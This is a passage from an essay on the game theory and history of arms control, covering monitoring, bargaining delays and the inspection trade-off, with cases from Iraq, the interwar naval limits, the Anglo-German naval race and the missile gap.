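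Trade gives better support to the link between ambition and enforcement. GATT members imposed authorised sanctions only once. When they agreed to much deeper commitments in the Uruguay Round and created the World Trade Organization, they also set deadlines for dispute panels and made approval of retaliation almost automatic. This is compatible with the argument of the 1995 book, since members who make larger promises face larger ordinary temptations to break them, and the mildest punishment that works must then be harsher.

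### When only one side sees the evidence

In Green and Porter's cartel model, every firm sees the same price. Rival governments usually have their own satellites and agents, and neither knows exactly what the other has seen. The economist Alexander Wolitzky has shown that deterrence can fail completely when information is private in this way.

Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, models a claimant who takes a share x of some resource and a responder who sees only a noisy signal of x. If the responder accepts, the claimant gets x and the responder gets 1 − x. If the responder contests the claim, both get nothing. The claimant can set x above 1, in which case the responder would rather contest the claim.

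Suppose they play once. Apart from equilibria in which the responder always fights, the claimant takes exactly the whole resource, and the responder fights only if the signal is bad enough. If the responder always accepted, the claimant would take even more, so there has to be some risk of conflict. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation as large as the resource, the two sides avoid conflict only 38 percent of the time. Each knows exactly what the other wants, so this conflict comes from imperfect monitoring alone. Assurances from the claimant do not help, because it would give the same assurance whatever it had taken.

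When the game repeats and both sides see the signal, trigger strategies can solve the problem. The claimant takes a modest share, and the responder contests any signal above a threshold. The threat of lasting conflict gives the claimant a reason to hold back and the responder a reason to enforce the threshold. If the responder lets a bad signal pass, the claimant learns that the threshold won't be enforced, and the agreement collapses. If the players are patient enough and very bad signals are strong evidence of a large claim, they can come close to any division of the resource with little conflict.

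This arrangement fails if only the responder sees the signal. Suppose the alarm is set at 108 and a government privately estimates its rival's arsenal at 109. If the treaty is working, the rival has complied and the estimate is wrong, so a response would start a pointless race. The government therefore ignores the estimate, since the rival cannot see it and will never know. It would ignore an estimate of 115 for the same reason. The rival can work this out and has no reason to comply. Wolitzky proves that in every equilibrium where the players' plans depend only on events both have seen, except that the responder may also use its latest signal, either the claimant takes everything or the responder always fights.

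That condition leaves open whether plans that also depend on a player's own past observations might do better. Wolitzky does not rule this out, though he expects any that work to be complicated and perhaps unrealistic. His model also has one side that claims and one that responds, whereas both parties to an arms treaty can cheat. Still, the problem is likely to arise wherever a side loses something by acting on a warning and nobody else can tell that there was one. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2024), a handbook chapter on the economics of conflict, draws a similar contrast between public misperceptions, which eventually give way to cooperation, and private ones, which can trap the two sides in conflict.

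Wolitzky advises committing in advance to publicise evidence. His example is cyberattacks, which firms and governments often conceal to avoid deciding how to respond. Without a prior commitment, a government that can choose what to reveal will keep quiet about evidence it would prefer not to act on. Deterrence requires only that the rival know what the watching state has seen, so the evidence does not have to reach the general public. A joint commission could be enough if both sides had to bring their estimates to it. Intelligence agencies are likely to object even to that, because a satellite photograph shows the rival how much the satellite can see.

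## The view that conflicting interests and the risks of inspection block arms control

Downs and Rocke asked how rivals can begin and maintain restraint when they mistrust each other and can't see each other's weapons clearly. Some critics reply that even well-informed rivals would often race, because they disagree about the terms of a limit or expect to gain more by winning than by sharing. Others point out that a government could remove most of the doubt about its weapons by letting inspectors in. In their view, arms control is rare because inspectors also learn things that would help an enemy.

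### Agreeing on terms before enforcing them

In the games described so far, the two states usually have only one way to cooperate. Real negotiators can choose among many limits, and most of these suit one side better than the other. In *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation*, Fearon therefore treats nearly every attempt at cooperation as two problems. The states first bargain over which agreement to have, then face a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each has a reason to break the agreement, especially the state that got the worse terms.

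In Fearon's model, two states can reach either of two agreements. Each state prefers a different one, but both would rather have either than none. Each holds out for its favourite, and the race continues until one gives in. Suppose the worse agreement is worth 5 a year more to a state than continuing the race, and the better one 6 more. If the state discounts the future by 10 percent a year, the extra 1 a year is worth 10 in total. Holding out for another month forgoes about 0.42, a twelfth of 5, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the rival gives in during that month is above 4.2 percent. If the state discounts the future by only 5 percent, the extra benefit is worth 20, and a chance above 2.1 percent is enough.

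When both sides reason in this way and neither gives in at the start, the average delay before they agree is

$$\frac{x-y}{r\,[\,1+c_1+c_2-(x-y)\,]}$$

Each year, the first state gets x from the agreement it prefers or y from the other, and the second state gets 1 − x or 1 − y. Without an agreement, the first state loses c₁ a year and the second loses c₂. The discount rate is r. In the example, x is 1, y is 0, and c₁ and c₂ are both 5.

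| Discount rate | Average delay | Chance of agreement within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 63% |
| 5% | 2 years | 39% |
| 1% | 10 years | 10% |

A long future therefore has two opposite effects. It makes an agreement easier to enforce, because a cheat has more to lose, but it also makes the better terms worth a longer fight. Patient states also mind each year of waiting less, so the race in this equilibrium lasts longer. Its average delays are the longest in the model, since in other equilibria one side may concede immediately. However patient the states are, the contest uses up the whole value of the better terms, and each side does no better on average than if it had conceded on the first day.

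Fearon also considers states that do not know how much the lack of an agreement costs their rival. A state with low costs can afford to wait, and waiting is how it proves this, because every state would claim to have low costs. Suppose that the better terms are worth 1 a year more than the worse ones, that costs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and that the discount rate is 10 percent. A state with a cost of 1.8 gives in after 14 months, and one with a cost of 1.2 holds out for 11 years. These strategies imply an average delay of about three years. (Fearon's formula gives nearly eleven, but that is when the more stubborn side would have given in. Agreement comes when the less stubborn side does.)

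A rival that wants a limit but ignores a gesture in the hope of better terms is a problem for the theory of cooperative gestures. None of the three rivals in Downs and Rocke's simulation behaves this way. A government that gets no response cannot tell such a rival from a deadlock state, which will never agree to mutual restraint. The two require different policies, because a rival that is holding out may agree once it believes that no further concession is coming. A larger gesture could persuade it to wait longer.

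The model allows only two agreements, but real negotiators can usually choose a compromise between them. Fearon concedes that bargaining theory does not clearly predict what happens when compromise is possible. The two sides typically agree at once if each knows everything about the other, but long delays remain possible when each has private information. One of Schelling's focal points might also end the contest early.

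### The early Cold War as a standoff

States have no reason to bargain hard over an agreement that they could not enforce. The cases with the worst enforcement problems therefore never reach serious negotiations, so a sample of serious negotiations is biased. To avoid this bias, Fearon looks at all of American and Soviet arms control in the 1950s and 1960s, including the years when nobody negotiated seriously.

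Part of that history supports the emphasis on monitoring. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory, and the Truman and Eisenhower administrations argued that disarmament could not be enforced without them. When the diplomat Averell Harriman denied that American inspectors would spy, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev replied that a mouse in a room with cheese will always take the cheese. Serious bargaining began with problems that did not require inspectors. In 1963 the two sides banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each could detect on its own, and satellites later let each count the other's missile launchers.

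Other evidence suggests that better monitoring would not have been enough. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista found that most American officials in the 1950s thought the country would be safer if it built up its arms. Dulles supported Eisenhower's 1955 "Open Skies" plan for mutual aerial inspection, but mainly to deflect public pressure for arms control. Evangelista concluded that the Americans had deadlock preferences, meaning that they were content to race. Fearon thinks that they were holding out for better terms. In a June 1955 memo, Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output", and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. He saw the race as a burden worth bearing until the Soviet Union accepted American terms, which fits Fearon's reading better than Evangelista's.

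The memo fits Fearon's interpretation well, but it records the view of one official. Evangelista argues that the military chiefs did not see the race as costly and could block concessions. One rivalry also cannot show that patient states hold out longer, and Fearon offers only a rough comparison on that point. Border disputes, where both sides expect a settlement to last, often continue for decades, while governments quickly agree on short-lived measures such as joint intervention in currency markets.

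### Racing and fighting with full information

Fearon's 2011 model of arming, introduced in the first section, shows that a race can occur even when neither side is uncertain about the other. If m is the ratio of forces that an attacker needs to win, two equal states each stop building at the first whole number of units above 1/(m − 1). A small advantage for the defender therefore means a long race. When m is 1.1, for example, each state stops at 11 units. In a fuller version of the model, the stopping point is higher when states value conquest more, when war is cheaper or when a sudden build-up is harder to notice. If arming to that point would cost too much, the states fight at the outset.

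Fearon also pairs a greedy state with one that wants only security, and again each knows the other's aims. The greedy state has no reason to build if its rival is sure to match it, and the security seeker has no reason to build if the greedy state is sure not to. Each therefore has to be unpredictable. Occasionally the greedy state builds when the security seeker does not, and then attacks or extorts concessions. On average, the security seeker builds more.

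The economists Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, explain why fully informed rivals might choose to fight when they could settle. A settlement divides what is available today but gives up the chance of a lasting advantage. As an invented example, suppose two rivals dispute an income of 100 per round. If they settle, each takes 50 and spends 10 on arms to protect its share. If they fight, the war destroys 40 of that round's income. The winner keeps the other 60, takes the full 100 in every later round and no longer needs to spend on arms.

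With even odds, fighting is worth 30 in the first round and 50 in each later one, while settling is worth 40 in every round. A state that cares little about the future should settle. If the next round counts for nine tenths as much as this one (a discount factor of 0.9), fighting is worth 480 in total and settling only 400. The two are equal at a discount factor of 0.5. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, reached the same conclusion in theory and confirmed it in a laboratory experiment, where open conflict became more likely as the future became more important. A long future favours restraint in a repeated prisoner's dilemma because each round leaves the next one unchanged, but it favours fighting here because a single victory changes every later round.

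In the illustration, however, the whole long-term advantage of war comes from no longer having to arm. If the rivals could settle and also disarm, each would get 50 in every round, and neither would ever gain by fighting. The result therefore depends on the assumption that the rivals cannot rely on an arms control agreement, and the illustration gives no reason for that assumption.

### Why states refuse to be inspected

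In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain why rivals seldom agree to limit their arms. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, although rivals could in principle agree on the balance of power that their arming would produce and save most of the money. Coe and Vaynman consider the obvious explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a government can make its arming visible by opening its bases and factories. If inspectors would catch any violation at once, a state could safely make an agreement even with a rival it knew to be hostile. They observe that Fearon's models of arming also depend on some concealment, since each side can build a certain amount before the other sees it and reacts.

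In their game, state A monitors state B, which may arm. They dispute something worth 1 per round. In each round, A either offers a division or takes a costly action such as war, sanctions or a build-up of its own, which ends the game. B chooses whether to open itself to inspection and whether to accept the offer. If B rejects the offer, the game ends in conflict. If B accepts, it can try to arm in secret, which costs k and succeeds with probability λ. A learns of a success immediately, because B wants to use its new strength to demand more. A detects a failed attempt with probability τ꜀ if B is closed and with a higher probability, τₒ, if B is open. There are no false alarms. Openness may also improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's.

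Without an agreement, B stays closed and tries to arm, and A either tolerates this or attacks. In the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman point out that B stays closed to protect its other military secrets, not to hide its arming, which A expects anyway.

An agreement without inspection, which they call a closed deal, is possible if and only if

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau_c(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\geq\; \delta\lambda\,(W-V_B)-k$$

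The left-hand side is what B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right-hand side is what it can expect to gain.

- S is the surplus that the agreement creates. It equals 1/(1 − δ), the value of the disputed goods for all time, minus V_A and V_B, what the two states would get without an agreement. A can use up to this amount to reward B for not arming.
- λ + τ꜀(1 − λ) is the chance that cheating ends the agreement. Either the attempt succeeds and everyone finds out, or it fails and A detects it.
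- W is what B could expect once it was armed, so W − V_B is how much better off it would be than without an agreement. Multiplying by λ allows for the chance of failure, and subtracting k allows for the cost of trying.
- δ, the discount factor, appears on both sides because both the loss and the gain come one round later.

Suppose δ is 0.9, so that the goods are worth 10 in total. Each attempt to arm costs 0.1 and succeeds one time in five. A war now would give A 6 and B 3 and destroy the remaining 1. Once armed, B could expect 8. A would rather fight than let B go on trying to arm, so V_A is 6, V_B is 3 and S is 1. B's temptation is 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 − 0.1 = 0.8. If A's spies and satellites catch half of all failed attempts, B's loss from cheating is only 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.54, so B would cheat and no closed deal is possible. A would have to catch at least 86 percent of failed attempts to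 make one possible.

### When inspection cannot help

B could raise the detection rate by admitting inspectors. An agreement of this kind, an open deal, has to meet two conditions. Coe and Vaynman call the first the transparency requirement. It is the same inequality with τₒ in place of τ꜀, except that if inspection has made war more attractive to A, the war values under inspection replace V_A and V_B. The second is the security requirement, which one can write as

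$$W_A^{\text{open}} + \left[\lambda W+(1-\lambda)V_B-\frac{k}{\delta}\right] \;\leq\; \frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

The first term is what A could get by attacking B after the inspections. The bracket is what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. The agreement has to offer each side at least what it could get this way, and the two amounts together cannot exceed the value of the goods.

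In the illustration, the bracket comes to 3.89. If A learned nothing of military use from inspection, the left-hand side would be 9.89, just under the limit of 10. So if inspection improves A's prospects in war by more than 0.11, or about 2 percent, A would rather attack than keep the agreement. The table is based on the assumption that this military benefit grows steadily, at B's expense, as the detection rate rises from 50 to 100 percent.

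| Benefit to A in war if B is completely open | Detection rate needed to deter B | Highest detection rate B can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.125 | 89% | 94% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 98% | 61% | No |

Inspection good enough to prove compliance may also expose weaknesses, a problem called the transparency-security trade-off. In the last row, no level of inspection would satisfy both states, although an agreement would save them from a war that both would regret. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is always possible if there is no trade-off, as in the first row, however quickly B could arm and however decisive its new weapons would be. Perfect detection would leave A facing the same danger as without an agreement, and both sides would save the cost of arming or war.

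The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors have to look for and what else they will see. Inspectors can check a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs by visiting a few large reactors and enrichment plants, but to check a ban on making that material into weapons they need access to many military bases, because the work is small in scale and resembles ordinary explosives testing. Inspection is also riskier for a dictatorship than for a country whose newspapers already report on its armed forces. Weapons that look like civilian products require more intrusive searches. An essay in War on the Rocks extends the warning about inspection to agreements on AI.

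Coe and Vaynman's claim that good monitoring removes the need for trust is true only where the trade-off is mild. Where it is severe, B has to trust A not to use what the inspectors learn, and whether B can do so depends on what A wants. A state with no wish to attack would gain little from knowing its rival's weak points, so B could admit the inspectors if it were sure that A had no such wish. Private information about aims, which Kydd and Jervis put at the centre of the problem, can therefore be one reason states refuse inspection.

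### Iraq after 1991

Coe and Vaynman looked for evidence in three settings that differ in period, weapons and the kinds of state involved. In each, they examined whether policymakers thought they could detect cheating without help and whether they feared what inspectors would learn.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It could not get that proof alone, because Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, and most of its biological programme became known only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Inspectors could have found out more, but the places they most needed to search were also the ones that kept Saddam safe. He lived in palaces big enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard.

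Saddam had reason to fear the inspections, because the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. High-level American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman draw here on research by Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for the usual explanation that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran.

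They conclude that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The evidence shows that inspection was dangerous for Saddam, but it does not establish this larger claim. If the United States wanted a different government in Iraq for its own sake, no inspection report would have satisfied it. Iraq also planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, so an agreement would have had to keep inspectors there indefinitely.

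### Why the interwar powers could limit battleships

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships but failed to limit armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to what each government could see for itself. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers reported on it. The British Admiralty considered inspection "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. It expected to notice a large excess of tonnage, though espionage could miss a small one.

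Armies and air forces were different because a country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked limits on these forces, as Allied inspectors had done in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, and France insisted on inspection. Britain refused because its stocks of war material were dangerously low; a minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help defend France against Germany, and inspection would have shown the French how little it could do to keep that promise. American officials similarly worried about what the Japanese might learn about the defences of the Philippines.

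This is the strongest of the three cases because the same governments negotiated over different weapons in the same years and succeeded only where they did not need inspectors. Coe and Vaynman found little support in the records for a rival explanation, that the governments tried to ban offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. Each government described the weapons it relied on most as defensive, and the conferences never agreed on a definition.

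### Two pairs of Cold War negotiations

Coe and Vaynman could not examine every possible Cold War agreement, so they compared two failed negotiations with two similar ones that succeeded. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles and bombers at their existing levels, with inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept Soviet inspectors either. In 1972 the two countries signed the first strategic arms agreement, which relied on satellites for verification. The agreement limited launchers because satellites could see missile silos but not the missiles themselves.

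More than satellites had changed between the proposed freeze of 1964 and the agreement of 1972. Coe and Vaynman mention in a note that the freeze would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers of weapons, which gave it a reason to refuse even with perfect monitoring. Their game leaves out such disputes over terms. One state makes an offer, the other accepts or rejects it, and they always reach a deal if both can gain from one. According to Fearon, once satellites had largely solved the problem of verification, the main difficulty in the talks that led to the 1972 agreement was deciding which missiles to count and what levels to set. Coe and Vaynman's theory is better at explaining why some agreements are impossible than at predicting when states will reach the possible ones.

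The second pair concerns intermediate-range missiles, which were small and mobile, so satellites could not count them reliably. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and the Americans eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into plants that worked on stealth technology and radar. By the time of the 1987 treaty, American engineers had devised a sensor for the exit of a Soviet missile factory. It measured the second stage of each missile through its canister and could tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 without showing inspectors how the SS-25 worked, which made the trade-off milder.

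The Soviet leadership also changed its mind about the danger of inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. The political leaders overruled him, having decided that inspections would embarrass the army more than endanger the country. That decision fits the theory, but it came from a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted agreements far more than his predecessors had. The theory does not distinguish between a government that has come to see inspections as less risky and one that has become more willing to accept the risk.

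The reasons governments give for rejecting arms control may also not be their real ones. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and take the blame. A government that does not want an agreement can demand too much inspection or object to any, then cite the trade-off as its reason.

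### How much of the world's arming this explains

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of all military spending in the past two centuries, adjusted for inflation. This shows that the cases are important, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending. The figure includes everything spent in these races, even what other disputes would have produced anyway. Coe and Vaynman conclude only that the trade-off could be responsible for a substantial portion of failures to control arms. They chose the cases for their variety and the Cold War pairs for their contrast, so a random sample of rivalries would be a better test of how often the trade-off is decisive.

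### What this leaves of Downs and Rocke's account

Coe and Vaynman list Downs and Rocke's 1990 book among works that overlooked the trade-off because they took for granted that monitoring would sometimes miss cheating. The criticism has some merit, since Downs and Rocke asked how a state should act on poor estimates of its rival's weapons but treated the quality of those estimates as given. If governments can improve the estimates by accepting inspectors, the quality is partly a choice, and a full theory has to explain why governments choose to remain uncertain.

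The best reply on Downs and Rocke's behalf is that when a state refuses inspection, its rivals must rely on imperfect monitoring. Coe and Vaynman's evidence suggests that refusal is common, and most of the superpower agreements they describe relied on what each side could see from outside. Even the 1987 treaty left room for some hidden violations. Governments that rely on imperfect monitoring still have to decide how much doubt to tolerate and how long to punish an apparent breach.

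Coe and Vaynman's model is less useful for those decisions because the watching state never mistakenly detects cheating. It can therefore threaten to end the agreement for good without risk of punishing an honest rival. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that false alarms would make agreements harder to sustain. The trigger strategies that Downs and Rocke adapted from the study of cartels deal with this problem.

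The two accounts are also closer than the criticism implies. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is any pattern of behaviour in which A rewards B's restraint or reacts to signs that B is arming. Deals need not be signed, so they include the unspoken limits that Downs and Rocke studied. The trade-off gives a reason to expect states to limit weapons that a rival can count from a distance, such as battleships and missile silos, while they continue to compete in whatever the rival cannot see.

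## What past arms races show about uncertainty and reciprocity

Growing arsenals alone do not show whether rivals have misread each other or want incompatible things. Decades later, however, historians can compare what each side believed with what the other was building, and what leaders said in public with what they wrote in private. Three races show how far misjudgement was to blame, and five Cold War episodes show how a rival responded when one side offered or practised restraint.

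### British alarms about France

Downs and colleagues studied several arms races, including the naval rivalry between Britain and France from 1840 to 1866. One of their main sources is a pamphlet that the politician Richard Cobden published in 1862 about three British "panics", in 1847–48, 1851–53 and 1859–61. Each time, politicians and newspapers warned that steamships would let France land an army before the Royal Navy could react, and called for more ships, militia or forts. Cobden used official figures to argue that the French navy had not gained on the British one. France did not invade, and between the second and third panics the two countries fought Russia as allies in the Crimean War.

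On Cobden's account, fear of a rival that had no plan to attack caused this race. But the third panic had a firmer basis. In 1858 France began building *Gloire*, the first ocean-going ironclad warship, which threatened to make Britain's large lead in wooden battleships worthless. Britain answered with the bigger *Warrior*, launched in 1860, and soon had more ironclads than France. A British admiral could reasonably have wanted *Warrior* even if he was sure France was peaceful at the time, because a lost lead might take years to recover.

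Cobden also campaigned for lower military spending, as did F. W. Hirst. Downs and colleagues also cite Hirst's 1913 book *The Six Panics*, which he wrote during the naval race with Germany. Both men wanted to show that such fears were groundless. The British probably exaggerated the danger of invasion, but the competition in new ships was real, and historians still disagree about how seriously Napoleon III meant to challenge Britain at sea.

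### Britain and Germany before 1914

Baliga and Sjöström cite the common view that mutual distrust, not any nation's desire for war, caused the arms race before the First World War. Germans feared that the Royal Navy would destroy their fleet in harbour without warning, as it had destroyed the Danish fleet at Copenhagen. In 1909 the British suspected Germany of secretly speeding up its shipbuilding and responded with a very large building programme of their own.

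But the two governments also wanted incompatible things. *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker 2015) describes the German navy laws of 1898 and 1900 as a plan to build two large warships for every three British ones. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the plan, wanted a fleet dangerous enough that Britain would have to accept Germany as an equal world power, which did not require winning a war. Britain would not give up clear superiority at sea. Better information about these aims would have given each side more reason to build.

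The German plan depended on a misjudgement of how much Britain would pay, though Tirpitz was right about what Britain wanted. According to *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (Seligmann 2016), he reckoned that a German fleet of 60 battleships would force Britain to keep at least 90, more than it could afford or crew. Britain instead raised taxes and built more and better ships. By 1914 it had 45 of the latest battleships and battle cruisers built or under construction, compared with Germany's 26. This resembles Fearon's contest between two states that each hold out for better terms without knowing the other's costs.

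Historians disagree about how much the German fleet mattered to British policy. Revisionists argue that the Admiralty worried more about French and Russian cruisers, which could attack trade across the oceans, and used the German scare to get money from the Treasury. Seligmann replies that the Russian navy had been destroyed by 1905, and that Britain stationed all of its new battleships in the North Sea, facing Germany. Bönker takes a middle position, arguing that other threats drove British building until well after 1906 and that Germany became a primary concern only around 1908. If Bönker is right, Germany was racing against Britain for a time before Britain reciprocated.

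### Churchill's naval holiday

Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, tried to stop the race with a public offer. On 18 March 1912 he told Parliament that if Germany built no large warships in 1913, when he expected it to build three, Britain would cancel the five it would otherwise build. The speech, printed in Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1912-13* (1912), presents this "holiday" as needing no negotiation or bargaining, since each side could watch the other's shipyards.

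It was therefore an offer of tacit bargaining, but Germany would have had to hold back first, because Britain normally started its ships after Germany had started its own. Churchill also threatened that Britain would lay down two ships for every one that Germany added to its existing plans. Osgood later advised against mixing offers with threats in this way.

The terms were less neutral than they sounded. Dropping five British and three German ships from the 1914 totals would have left 40 against 23, almost the same ratio as before, so Germany would have had to accept permanent second place. But Churchill had argued in the same speech that the number of ships left over after equal losses, not the ratio, decides a naval battle. By that measure, the holiday would have cut Britain's lead from 19 ships to 17, a small gain for Germany.

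Maurer (2014) follows the German response through the diplomatic records. Kaiser Wilhelm sent a polite message that such an arrangement was possible only between allies, and Germany gave no official reply. Churchill repeated the offer on 26 March 1913, with four British ships against two German ones. According to a cable report in Papers Past's *Britain and Germany*, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told parliament in April that the proposal was a great step forward and that Germany would wait for something concrete. Privately, his government told London that it did not want to hear of the holiday again. Churchill made the offer a third time in October 1913. The Spectator (1913) reported that he thought relations had improved enough for the two governments to discuss it. In February 1914 Tirpitz told a parliamentary committee that he knew of the proposal only from the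 newspapers, and that Germany would reject a formal one too.

Germany refused because it wanted a political agreement with Britain before it would discuss ships, and because it did not want to fix its inferiority in place. It did not simply misunderstand the offer, and poor monitoring cannot explain the refusal, since both sides could count battleships. Within Germany, Bethmann Hollweg and successive treasury ministers wanted to build less, but Tirpitz could block them and had the Kaiser's support. In 1913 Tirpitz complained that parliament was becoming less hostile to a holiday. As he feared, a gesture that fails to move a rival government may still help that government's domestic opponents.

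Baliga and Sjöström treat Churchill as a sincere dove whose offer met a German hawk, "thereby triggering an arms race". But the race had been in the open since 1908, before Churchill made his offer. His sincerity is also in dispute. Bönker regards the talk of naval holidays as pure propaganda, while Maurer thinks Churchill meant it. Churchill's own explanation in May 1914 partly supports both views. He told the prime minister that he expected no agreement but wanted to set out the idea clearly in case it ever became possible, and he hoped a German refusal would help him defend naval spending against critics in his own party.

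Britain may have achieved more by outbuilding Germany than through the offers. *Britannia Victorious* (Seligmann 2024) cites a report by the British naval attaché in Berlin that Britain's evident resolve had discredited the Germans who wanted a still larger fleet. The attaché was judging his own country's policy, though, and Tirpitz was still asking for more money in the spring of 1914.

### The missile gap

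Ignorance played a much larger part in the American "missile gap" of the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, many Americans believed that it would soon have far more of these missiles than the United States. "The Coming Missile Gap", an article in *Time*, forecast 400 to 500 Soviet missiles by mid-1963, against 200 to 250 American ones.

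In August 1960, the agencies had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviet Union was producing missiles and could not positively identify any launch site apart from the test range, according to the estimate published in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*. They still had to give a number, and their numbers differed widely. The next table compares the estimates with what the agencies later found.

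| Estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier estimate (missiles on launchers) | 140–200 | – |
| August 1960, director of central intelligence | – | 400 |
| August 1960, air force | – | 700 |
| August 1960, army and navy | – | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | – |
| September 1961, majority | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961, air force | about 50 | about 250 |
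| Later finding | 4, plus the test range | 105–120 (in October) |

The first row comes from the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, in which every agency thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to have more than 200 missiles by mid-1961. The last row comes from the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8–63* (1963). By then the agencies knew that the Soviet Union had deployed its bulky first missile at only four launchers, all at one complex, and had waited for a better one.

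New evidence caused the estimates to collapse in 1961. As late as June, the CIA (1961) could not confirm any launch site beyond the test range. In early September, opinion in the government still ranged from "a few" launchers to 125, according to a briefing published by the State Department. Later that month, the agencies reported in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) that they had identified three complexes, all unfinished, and had good coverage of more than half of the territory where launchers were most likely to be.

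A rough calculation shows why finding so little was informative. Suppose that launchers stood in groups of eight, as at the best-photographed site, and that each group had an even chance of lying in the covered half. If the Soviet Union had 50 working launchers, or about six groups, the chance of missing all of them would be one in 64. With 150 launchers, or about 19 groups, it would be less than one in 500,000. An army intelligence chief had made a similar argument in 1960. He objected that the other agencies were discarding negative evidence as insufficient and would therefore overestimate the threat. The argument was weaker then because the agencies had searched much less of the country.

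Beliefs about Soviet aims also affected American estimates of Soviet missiles. In 1960 the air force's intelligence chief, who gave the highest estimate, argued that Soviet leaders would seek enough superiority to force their will on the United States or destroy it. In 1961 he listed the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy" among his reasons for thinking that it had many missiles. A government that does not know what its rival has built may base its estimate on what it thinks the rival wants, and the estimate then looks like independent proof of hostile aims.

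The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev added to American fears by boasting about his missiles. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, name deceptive Soviet announcements as one cause of the misperception, along with secrecy, limited intelligence, biased analysis and the genuine success of the missile tests. States that misrepresent their strength are often trying to hide weapons, but Khrushchev hoped to gain by claiming weapons he did not have. His boasts also gave the United States a reason to build, and it started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, although the missile gap turned out to be in its favour.

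It is less clear that the error caused the American build-up. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*|CIA paper 

from 1968 contains the agency's own view, that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* puts more weight on election politics, and credits President Eisenhower with a more careful view of the balance than his critics had. The United States also went on building after September 1961, and by 1967 had 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in that year that better information about Soviet plans would have led to a smaller American force. But he had settled on 1,000 after the gap had disappeared, under pressure from an air force that wanted more.

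The agencies later made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet buildup. In 1963 they expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 launchers by mid-1969 and saw no sign that it was trying to match the United States. By mid-1969 the Soviet Union had about a thousand. Analysts could count existing launchers in satellite images, but the images could not show how many the Soviet leaders would decide to build.

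### The Soviet disarmament proposal of May 1955

On 10 May 1955 the Soviet Union accepted much of what Western governments had been asking for in disarmament talks. It agreed to their proposed limits of 1 to 1.5 million troops each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. It also offered inspection posts at ports, railway junctions and airfields. In September the United States withdrew support for all its earlier positions while it reviewed its policy.

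Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, used declassified American records to find out why the negotiations failed. The two sides had been close to agreement on the main terms, so he blamed the failure on the American deadlock preferences that Fearon disputes. He concluded that tit for tat overlooks groups at home that favour arming, because it treats each state as a single player. He also concluded that Osgood's plan assumes the main obstacle is in leaders' minds, but a friendlier image of the Soviet Union would not have changed what those groups wanted.

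The proposal committed the Soviet Union to nothing unless the West accepted it, so it was weak evidence of Soviet aims. The Soviet Union did then cut its forces, from about 5.8 million in 1955 to 3.6 million, according to figures that Khrushchev published in 1960 and that Western analysts generally accept. American forces also shrank, from about 2.9 million to 2.5 million, but Eisenhower was already cutting them to save money and rely more on nuclear weapons, so the totals alone could wrongly suggest reciprocity.

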